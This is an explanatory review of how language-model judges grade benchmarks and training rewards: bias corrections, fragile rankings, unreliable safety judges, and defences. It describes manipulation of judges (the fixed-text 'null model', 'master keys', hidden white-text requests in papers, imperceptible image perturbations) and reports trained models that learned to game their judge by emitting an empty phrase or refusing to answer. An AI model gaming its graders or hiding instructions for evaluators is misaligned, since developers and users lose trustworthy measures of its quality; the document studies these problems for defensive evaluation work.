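*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a paper on training methods, explains that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model. If nearly all of a candidate's answers are much longer than the reference model's, tanh is close to 1 on nearly every question, so the length term is almost constant and the regression can't distinguish it from the model term. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem.

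The regression also includes a penalty that keeps φ small, so it tends to attribute an advantage to the model's quality when length could also explain it. This probably leaves some length bias in the score of a model that always writes long answers. Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to guard against manipulation. They assumed an attacker who knew the formula and altered GPT-4's answers so that their poor quality looked like an effect of length. Without the penalty, the altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The penalty reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

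Longer answers can be better because they add useful detail, and the length correction removes the part of that benefit that the regression links to length. The corrected score estimates how answers would compare if they were equally long, which may not be the comparison users care about. The correction also doesn't account for the judge's other preferences, such as a preference for lists, unless someone adds them to the regression.

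### Style control

Arena-Hard-Auto's correction covers more features. Li and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to include four differences between the two answers: length and the densities of headings, bold text and lists.

logit P(i beats j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + Σ βₖ × (difference in feature k)

The program ranks the models by their strengths s and leaves out the style terms. This follows the method Chatbot Arena's operators apply to human votes. Their published ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, includes an example.

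To test the correction, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style.

| Instruction | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Chatty tone | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking a model for more detail raised its score by nine points without style control and lowered it by two with style control. Li and colleagues conclude that manipulating length or markdown cannot raise a style-controlled score. Their results support this for the instructions they tried, but with style control, the version told to use markdown scored seven points below the ordinary one. Either the instruction made the content worse or style control overcorrects. If it overcorrects, a model could lose points for using headings where they help.

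Li and colleagues found that style control also raised the benchmark's correlation with a style-controlled human ranking, from 0.949 to 0.986. Because the human ranking had the same correction, this is evidence that the judge and the voters agree once style is controlled for, but it doesn't establish that style should be ignored.

### How many votes decide first place?

Removing a bias does not make a ranking stable if the best models are almost equal. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because testing every possible set would take far too long, they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

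| Data | Who judged | Removals that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |

The changes are certain because the researchers recalculated every ranking. Their search was approximate, so an even smaller set might have been enough in some cases.

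The two human votes on Chatbot Arena were losses by the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote's pull on a score depends on how far the result is from the expected one. A loss to an equal opponent is half a win below expectation, while a loss to an opponent that should lose 95% of the time is 0.95 of a win below it. A single careless vote can therefore matter a great deal. (The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* has these losses belonging to the leader, but removing a leader's losses would only strengthen its lead.)

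These results show that the margins at the top are narrow, not that the judges are biased. Neither human nor model judging was consistently more fragile, and basketball results, which involve no judge of quality, were about as fragile as the model-judged Chatbot Arena data. A judge with a strong preference for long answers could produce wide margins and a very stable ranking that was wrong. The test also removes the votes chosen to disrupt the ranking most, so losing nine votes at random would not necessarily change the leader.

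Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because of its carefully written questions and expert annotators. The annotators can't fully explain this, because the ranking was also fairly robust when a language model was the judge. The MT-Bench data also cover only six models, and large gaps between those models would make first place harder to overturn.

### How much does the ranking depend on the judge?

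Li and colleagues had four judges grade the same 20 models on Arena-Hard-Auto and compared each judge's ranking with the ranking from human votes. The correlation was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of the best two judges raised the correlation to 0.97. GPT-4 Turbo alone ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and ranked Anthropic's lower.

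Dubois and colleagues found much less disagreement between judges. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked five models in the same order. But Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28% when Claude was the judge, 33% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 46% when Mistral Large was the judge. Changing the judge is less likely to reorder five models that are far apart in performance than 20 models that include close competitors. Even when the ranking is stable, a published win rate means little without the name of the judge.

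The evaluation template also matters. AlpacaEval's developers compared GPT-4's judgments under several templates with the majority opinion of human annotators, and checked how well each template reproduced a human ranking of nine models.

| Grader | Agreement with human majority | Correlation with human ranking | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval template | 69.2% | 0.97 | 68% |
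| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm template | 66.4% | 0.85 | 60% |
| GPT-4, LMSYS template | 65.3% | 0.98 | 74% |
| One human annotator | 65.7% | 1.00 (by definition) | 64% |
| Program that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 | 100% |

The three GPT-4 graders differ in wording, and the LMSYS one also kept the answers in a fixed order. The correlations are rough because they cover only nine models. The program in the last row, which only counts characters, agrees with people nearly as often as a human annotator does, yet it ranks models poorly. Its errors all favour models that write long answers, so averaging over more questions can't cancel them. Of the three GPT-4 graders, the LMSYS one has the lowest agreement on single verdicts but the best ranking, presumably because more of its errors cancel out.

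### Circular preferences and the choice of reference model

Ranking models by their win rate against one reference model assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Position bias alone can break this rule. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

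Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often such circles occur on AlpacaEval's instructions. They ran every comparison twice in each order and averaged the results, which removes most of the effect of position. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 4% of instructions gave circular preferences when the three models differed widely in quality and 8% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21–23% in every case. Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a circle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible outcomes), so GPT-3.5 Turbo was hardly better than chance on this test.

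The circles that remain after the answer order is balanced need another explanation. A judge may, for instance, prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for detail. Changing the instructions doesn't seem to help much. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on training judges to avoid circles, reports that Xu, Ruis and colleagues tried six templates and achieved only limited improvements.

When the researchers averaged over all the instructions, they found no circles among the 20 models, but the ranking still depended on the reference model. Suppose A beats reference model R 60% of the time and C beats it 57% of the time, while against reference model S, A wins 55% of the time and C wins 58%. There is no circle, but A ranks above C with R as the reference and below C with S. In the study, the order of the models changed in this way when the reference was switched between Llama 3 70B and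 Claude 3 Opus.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry ranking. This raised Kendall's correlation with the human ranking, which depends on how many pairs of models both rankings put in the same order, from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, that means 13 of the 190 pairs are in the wrong order instead of 17. The gain is small given that a full tournament needs 190 match-ups instead of 19. Another version chooses opponents close to a new model's estimated strength, so adding a model to a leaderboard of 100 takes about seven match-ups instead of 99.

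### Safety results depend on the judge too

Safety researchers use judges to count successful jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce harmful material it would normally refuse to write. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge marks at least one output as harmful. The judge's errors therefore carry over into the model's published safety results.

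In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers from Munich and Montreal checked safety judges against human labels for 6,642 outputs. The outputs came from four open models under five kinds of attack. StrongREJECT, a judge that many jailbreak studies use, had flagged all of them as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Nearly four in five of the flags were false. (The paper's percentages for harmful and harmless outputs are the wrong way round.)

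The researchers then tested four other judges built for safety work, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs so that guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures), barely better than guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the output. On unaltered harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, but up to 58% for outputs from Gemma 27B. Making a judge stricter or more lenient didn't solve the problem. For JailJudge, one of the four, the chance of giving a harmful output a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

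Safety judges may be more accurate on other outputs than these figures suggest. The test included only outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so it left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The annotators also counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A judge with a stricter definition would disagree with them even if it applied that definition correctly. The four judges were specialised open models, not the leading general models of 2026. But attack studies depend on these contested outputs, because an attack counts as a success if a single output is flagged as harmful.

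Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false flag in N independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^N

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that produces only harmless outputs has a 1% chance of being counted as a success after one attempt and a 63% chance after 100. Best-of-N, an attack that may generate up to 10,000 outputs per request, can therefore appear successful without producing anything harmful. In one of the study's comparisons, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flags that were correct. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that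 at least one flagged output is a real success rises from 22% with one flag to 71% with five.

Agreement between the judges did not guarantee correct grades, because on some types of request they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The researchers also propose a benchmark limited to the 41 types of request that judges grade most accurately, on which average accuracy reaches 70%. Part of that gain is automatic, since the researchers selected these types for high accuracy. A benchmark like this could also miss subtler harms that are hard for judges to recognise.

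*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far a change of grader can alter a comparison. The study tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. The first grader was a program that counted any output without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's written criteria. The table shows the average success rates for four of the attacks.

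| Type of attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in a rarely used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rephrasing by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The language attack was the most successful of the eight under the first two graders and the least successful under the third. The classifier was harsher than the Qwen3 judge on fiction but far more lenient on rare languages, so overall strictness alone doesn't explain why the attacks' ranking changed.

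Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the full set, so we can't tell from these figures which grader was most accurate. But their review of 50 outputs from one model explains part of the gap. In 31, the model had only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses nor answers it. The researchers also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each. Llama 2 appeared to fail on all 50 under the phrase check and on half under the Qwen3 judge.

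## Can a submission win without answering the question?

A judge's biases can change a developer's place on a leaderboard even if the developer doesn't try to exploit them, but a developer who does try can gain much more. The best-known demonstration is the "null model" of Zheng, Pang and colleagues, a program that returns the same text for every question. In October 2024, it matched or beat the best verified models on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench.

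### The null model

The researchers assumed a cheater who knew the evaluation templates and could send queries to the judge, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but could not see the judge's parameters or the benchmark questions.

Some of the texts that researchers tried praised themselves or told the judge to choose them, and these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The judge receives the template and the submission as one text and can confuse the two, and the text that worked exploited this. The researchers wrote that text by hand and then tuned it automatically, using questions from a separate public dataset.

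| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best verified real model | 51.3% | 57.5% | 82.6 | 8.96 |
| Fixed text, written by hand | 59.5% | 76.8% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Fixed text, tuned automatically | 76.9% | 86.5% | 83.0 | 9.55 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, the null model's lead of 0.4 points is smaller than the margin of error, so it only tied with the best real model. On AlpacaEval, an entry from outside the verified list had a raw win rate of 77.6%, slightly above the null model's. Balancing the order of answers on Arena-Hard-Auto didn't protect against the null model, because the researchers had designed its text to win in either position.

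Length control, which raises the win rates of short answers to offset the judge's preference for long ones, helped the cheat. It added 17 points to the handwritten text's win rate and 10 to the tuned text's. The null model's text was short, at about 205 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, compared with an average of 662 for the best real model. The adjustment may be fair for a concise, honest answer, but it also raised the null model's win rate, which had nothing to do with the quality of its answer.

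The researchers also tested two open judges, Llama 3 8B and 70B. The handwritten text had length-controlled win rates of only 2.9% and 0.4%. After much more tuning than the GPT-4 version had received, the text reached 95.4% and 95.1%. The researchers suggest that the handwritten text failed on the Llama models because they were worse at following instructions, which would mean that a more capable judge can be easier to fool.

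A person can easily spot a text that never answers the question, so a more realistic cheat would be to attach the manipulative text to a real answer. When the researchers did this with answers from GPT-3.5, the win rates were high before tuning and above 90% after it.

### Do newer judges resist?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the null-model experiment with judges from 2025 or 2026. The 86.5% figure therefore describes only one judge from 2023. Related tests on newer models give mixed results.

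The closest case is a small Llama model that learned to exploit judges during training, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). With GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as the judge, it won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard 2.0 by refusing to answer and justifying the refusal.

Near-empty answers can also pass. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, eight of them on attacks against the judge itself. One of the eight found "master keys", trivial texts that judges accept as correct solutions. In the worst cases, judges including GPT-4o and Claude 4 accepted them 80–90% of the time. According to the review, this happens because judges tend to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the submitted answer.

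*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) found much more resistance when it tried master keys on five judges of security findings. Three of the judges changed no verdicts, and the most susceptible changed two of its ten (20%). With so few cases, a judge that changed none could still change its verdict about a quarter of the time in a larger test.

Attackers may not need access to the judge they want to fool. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack tuned on Llama 3 8B that succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. In another of the reviewed studies, attacks succeeded 50–68% of the time against open models and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

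### A broader test of attacks

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the widest range of attacks. Its test system, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 judges. (The review by Al Masoud and colleagues describes an earlier version with 7 defences and 12 judges.) The attacker controls only the submission, and can't change the template or see competing answers.

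For each task, a weak model writes a poor answer, which people check to make sure it really is poor. The attack then alters this answer. In pairwise grading, the attack succeeds if the judge fails to choose a good reference answer over the altered one. In pointwise grading, the researchers calculate an adjusted rise:

adjusted rise = (new score − old score) / 10 − (new quality − old quality)

The quality values come from a separate automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1. Any adjusted rise above zero counts as a success.

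This rule overstates how often attacks succeed. Suppose the judge gives the answer a 3 both before and after the attack, but the added text lowers the answer's measured quality from 0.5 to 0.4. The adjusted rise is 0.1, so the attack counts as successful even though the score hasn't changed. The size of the rise is therefore more informative than the success rate. The table shows averages over seven attacks. JudgeLM is a family of models trained for grading.

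| Judge | Attacks counted as successful | Average adjusted rise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 0.26 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 76.7% | 0.25 |
| JudgeLM 13B | 62.3% | 0.17 |

GPT-5 looks vulnerable when judged by the attacks' success rate, but fairly robust when judged by the size of the change, since its scores rise by an average equivalent to just over one point on a ten-point scale. An average can also hide a serious weakness, because a cheat can choose whichever attack works best. One of the seven attacks produced an adjusted rise of 0.86 on GPT-OSS-120B, almost the whole scale.

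The pairwise results are easier to interpret. On translations, judges facing the strongest attack failed to choose the good answer 51% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the failure rate was 74% for descriptions of computer code and 70% for news summaries, both worse than guessing, and about 30% for maths, logic and factual knowledge. Some of these failures would have happened without an attack, but the difference between subjects is plausible, because a wrong number is easier to check than a claim that a summary is well written.

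Al Masoud and colleagues also reported, in the earlier version of the study, that the choice of template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. The later version has a similar gap. Averaged over three attacks on translations, Llama 3.1 8B failed 1.1% of the time with the Arena-Hard template and 42.8% with a template from Google. But for Mistral 7B, the Arena-Hard template was the worst of the three standard ones, with a 61.7% failure rate.

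Li, Xu and colleagues then searched for a more robust template and say that the one they found consistently outperforms the existing ones. It reduced Mistral's failure rate to 17.5%. But OpenChat 3.5, the judge they used in the search, had a failure rate of 6.1% with the new template, compared with 2.1% with the Arena-Hard template they started from. A template that protects one judge may not protect another, so a developer has to test the template and the judge together.

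The researchers also tried to manipulate PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks barely changed its scores. The researchers then revised one flawed answer, guided only by the scores the service returned, and added irrelevant text of various lengths. The flaws remained, but the overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10. On the Plus version, the score was about 1 at some lengths and 8 at another. Since the score moved in both directions and the test used only one answer, this is better evidence of unstable grading than of a reliable way to cheat.

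### Changing the judge instead of the answer

Some attackers can influence the judge itself. Al Masoud and colleagues report that altering 1% of a judge's training data tripled the score of an attacker's model. Another study in their review changed only the rubric. The judge still performed well on the benchmark used to check it, but its accuracy on the targeted material fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the manipulated rubrics better written than the originals.

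A good result on a standard benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a rubric is safe to use. Organisations that let several people edit a rubric need to record the changes and test each version on the kind of answers it will grade.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some researchers have already tried to manipulate language models that review their papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 *Nature* report that researchers had hidden requests for favourable reviews in their manuscripts, for example in white text on a white background. A human reviewer doesn't see the request, but software that extracts the text passes it to the model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was given to process as an instruction.

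Early tests gave conflicting results on whether hidden requests in a paper can improve its review. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small trial in which GPT-4o reviewed two rejected papers with a hidden request, repeated five times. GPT-4o still criticised the papers when the request was to leave out criticism. The request for a positive review had no demonstrable effect, because GPT-4o rated the papers very highly without it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that hidden requests made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. But in *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues often obtained full marks from leading models, both with a fixed request and with one tuned against a simulated reviewer.

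A hidden request can't do much for a paper that would score highly anyway, so a fair test needs papers that the model would otherwise rate poorly. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 898 papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They measured the effect on papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10. A single request, invisible to human readers, raised a substantial share of low-scoring papers to acceptance level, though the effect varied sharply between model families.

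The researchers used the same request for every paper and did not tune it to any particular model, so the attack was much simpler than the tuned null model. The result is the clearest evidence here that models in use in 2026 can still mistake text in a submission for instructions, although it comes from paper reviewing, not from the benchmarks that the null model exploited.

Conferences have responded with new rules. ICLR 2026 treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. ICML 2026, another large AI conference, has two policies on using language models in reviewing and permits reviewers to use models that meet its privacy requirements. A ban on using language models in reviewing would be hard to enforce. In a *Nature* survey that Li, Xiong and colleagues cite, more than half of researchers said they already used AI tools when reviewing, often against the rules.

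### Attacks on judges that see images

An image can fool a judge without containing any instructions. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) altered images in ways that people can't see but that raised the judge's score. They assumed the attacker could alter the image but not the template, and the main form of the attack changed each pixel by at most a small fixed amount.

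The researchers tested judges that rate image quality and judges that check image safety. Some turn the probability of a "yes" into a score, some combine the answers to many narrow questions, and others write an assessment with a rating. Attacks adapted from earlier research inflated the scores given by all three types, but often only to a limited extent, because a change tuned to one scoring method may not work on another. The researchers then developed an attack that transferred better between scoring methods. A developer could use such an attack to raise an image generator's place on a leaderboard, and it could also make a harmful image pass a safety check.

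Separating instructions from submitted text would not stop this kind of attack, because the manipulation is in the pixels.

### How well do defences work?

Li, Xu and colleagues compared eight defences on translations. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 59.7%, which we calculated by adding the reported reduction to the rate that remained.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeed | Honest use preserved |
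|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Split the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Reject answers with surprising passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Reject answers that are surprising overall | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Ask a language model to detect manipulation | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Separate instructions and answers by formatting, and filter reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Mark where the answer starts and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
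| Add a warning to the instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Repeat the instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |

(For the three methods that reject answers, the last column is the share of honest answers accepted. For the others, it measures how well the scores of honest answers are preserved. The formatting method had a different starting point, 66.3%, so it did reduce attacks slightly.)

The defences that stopped many attacks also made the grading of honest answers much less accurate. The language-model detector rejected a third of honest answers. If 10 of 1,000 submissions were manipulative, it would wrongly reject about 330 of the other 990, so at least 97% of its rejections would be mistakes. These rates also varied greatly between translation directions, so a developer would have to measure them again for other material.

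Li, Xu and colleagues consider this detector the best overall compromise. They score each defence by averaging the attack success rate and the percentage of honest use lost, so lower is better. The detector scores 30.3, but using no defence scores 29.9 (the average of 59.7 and zero), which is better than any of the eight defences. The measure gives equal weight to attack success and lost honest use, which may not suit either a leaderboard with prize money or a school that grades essays.

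#### Separating the submission from the instructions

In theory, the most direct remedy is to show the judge which text is the submission. The table above shows no benefit from marking the submission's start and end. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted criminal investigations, cites a much better result from a 2024 study of "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that a model can distinguish that text from its instructions. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of prompt injection from over 50% to below 2%. The study was about prompt injection in general, so the reduction may not be the same for judges. Its researchers also warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

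#### Filters

Some filters use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Zheng, Pang and colleagues set their filter's threshold high enough to accept every answer in a sample from GPT-4 Turbo, and the handwritten text with the 76.8% win rate also passed. The stricter perplexity filters in the table stopped more attacks but rejected more than half of the honest answers. Al Masoud and colleagues cite another test in which three detectors missed 40–100% of the attacks designed to look natural.

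Filters that search for instructions can also miss false claims that don't tell the judge to do anything, such as a statement that an expert has already checked the submission. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) recommends comparing the verdicts of several models to detect such manipulation. But these claims don't always work. The forensic paper cites an experiment in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

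#### Secret templates

A benchmark's operators could keep their template secret and publish only a paraphrase. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested this by tuning their text on four paraphrases written by ChatGPT and then using it on the original template. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the text had a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%, compared with 95.4% when they tuned it on the original. Paraphrasing gave almost no protection against this attack. A secret template with a different structure might work better, but they didn't test one.

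#### Several judges

A cheat that works on one judge may fail on another. In a study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, attacks got past individual defences 32–67% of the time but succeeded only 10–19% of the time against a committee of seven different models. The committee was the strongest defence in that study, but it needs seven model calls per verdict. Attacks transferred between open models 50–63% of the time, so a committee of seven similar models would offer less protection.

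#### Trained resistance

Developers can also train a judge on examples of manipulation. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the researchers who discovered the master keys trained a judge on near-empty answers labelled as wrong. It then accepted almost none of them, and its other grades were about as good as GPT-4o's. This is the best result of any defence here, but it applies to a narrow kind of attack. The researchers could also generate new master keys automatically, so a list of forbidden texts would soon be outdated.

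Training a model to grade doesn't provide the same protection. In the RobustJudge study, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time on models trained for grading and 75.6% on general-purpose open models.

An attacker who knows the defence can also adapt to it. Zhou and colleagues developed a defence for AI reviewers that greatly reduced the success of hidden requests, but an adaptive attacker could partly get around it. Li, Xu and colleagues did not test attackers who knew the defence, so the success rates in their table may be too low for such attackers.

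#### Human audits and submission rules

A human auditor would expose the null model after reading one answer. Audits can also limit subtler cheating. If a developer manipulates 5% of the answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions (about 40), the raw win rate can rise by at most five points. An auditor who reads 50 answers chosen at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one manipulated answer (1 − 0.95^50). At three minutes per answer, the audit takes two and a half hours.

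The auditor must read the exact text that the judge receives and recognise the manipulation. An instruction hidden in a PDF may be invisible on the page but obvious in the extracted text. Comparing the page with the extracted text would reveal it.

Submission rules such as ICLR's give organisers grounds to penalise an author when an audit finds hidden instructions. They don't help when manipulation goes undetected, and an anonymous entrant on a public leaderboard has less to lose than a researcher with a reputation. Leaderboard operators could require entrants to identify themselves and provide access to the model, so that the operators can generate the answers. This would stop a developer from editing the answers, but not from submitting a program like the null model. Someone would still have to read a sample of the answers.

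## What happens when a judge's grade is used as a training reward?

When a judge's grades serve as the reward in training, a model can learn to exploit a weakness in the judge throughout its answers, even though nobody was looking for that weakness. Cheating on a leaderboard, by contrast, requires a person to look for one.

### How a grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the "policy") writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For a maths problem, the grader can be a program with an answer key. For medical advice or an essay, it is usually a judge. In rubric-based training, the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met:

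R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if the judge considers criterion k met and 0 if not, and wₖ is the criterion's weight.

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others written for the same question. If the rewards in the group have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, answer i has an advantage of

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question it can't solve, and the judge wrongly accepts one of them. That answer has an advantage of 2.65, and the seven rejected ones have −0.38 each. If the judge had rejected all eight, the rewards would all equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question. Wrongly accepted answers therefore influence training most on questions the model can't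 yet answer, where no other answer earns a reward.

### How a rare error spreads

Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain something that the judge wrongly accepts. A developer who reads a few dozen answers may well miss it. The chance that at least one such answer appears is 63% in 100 samples, and over 99% in a training batch of 512 (64 questions with eight answers each). Rewarding these answers makes similar ones a little more likely, so later batches contain more of them.

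In a rough model, the odds of an answer that exploits the judge rise by 10% with every update. The share of such answers then grows from 1% to 10% in 25 updates, to 50% after 48 and to 90% after 71. Training looks normal for a while, and then the exploit spreads quickly. Real training is less regular, because the exploit's advantage shrinks as it becomes common or as honest answers improve.

None of this requires the model to intend to cheat or to know anything about the judge, because the update depends only on the rewards. The small Llama model that won Arena-Hard comparisons by refusing to answer also learned this habit in training.

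Tests run before training may not reveal the problem. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out that a model's answers change as it trains, so a learned reward has to grade texts that are less and less like the ones it was trained on.

### A model that stopped answering

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the "master keys" mentioned earlier, began with a failed training run. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 30,000 questions with reference answers, and the larger Qwen 2.5 72B judged whether each answer matched the reference. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model gave the same short phrase 94% of the time. The phrase contained no solution, but the judge marked about 90% of the model's answers correct.

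The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty responses on five sets of questions. The judges again had the reference answer, and any acceptance was an error. In the table, the worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any single response on any one set.

| Judge | Wrongly accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
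| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are earlier models trained to check answers. The worst-case range of 80–90% that Al Masoud and colleagues give for a group of judges is too high for two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 4.

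Qwen 2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on ordinary answers, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. That test could not expose the judge's weakness to empty answers, because models rarely submit them until training rewards them for doing so.

To build the resistant judge mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it as an incorrect answer. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B on the combined set, which contained none of the ten test responses. The smaller judge's grades agreed closely with those of humans (a kappa of 0.90), so it hadn't just become stricter on all answers.

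Much of the resistance probably came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7B model and used only the 160,000 graded answers, had a false acceptance rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Multi-sub RM also used a different template. The extra examples made more difference to the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The paper doesn't report a training run with the new judge, so we don't know whether a model trained against it would improve or find a different exploit.

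Simpler fixes had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average false acceptance rate of Qwen 2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7B model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, reduced the 72B model's rate from 87.6% to zero on school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. The maths result is consistent with judges solving the problem themselves instead of checking the answer, but doesn't prove that they do.

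### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to say when a model starts exploiting its judge, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias:

reward = judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and 0 otherwise. The judge's score without the bonus served as the measure of quality. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on health questions or on following instructions, with one feature per run.

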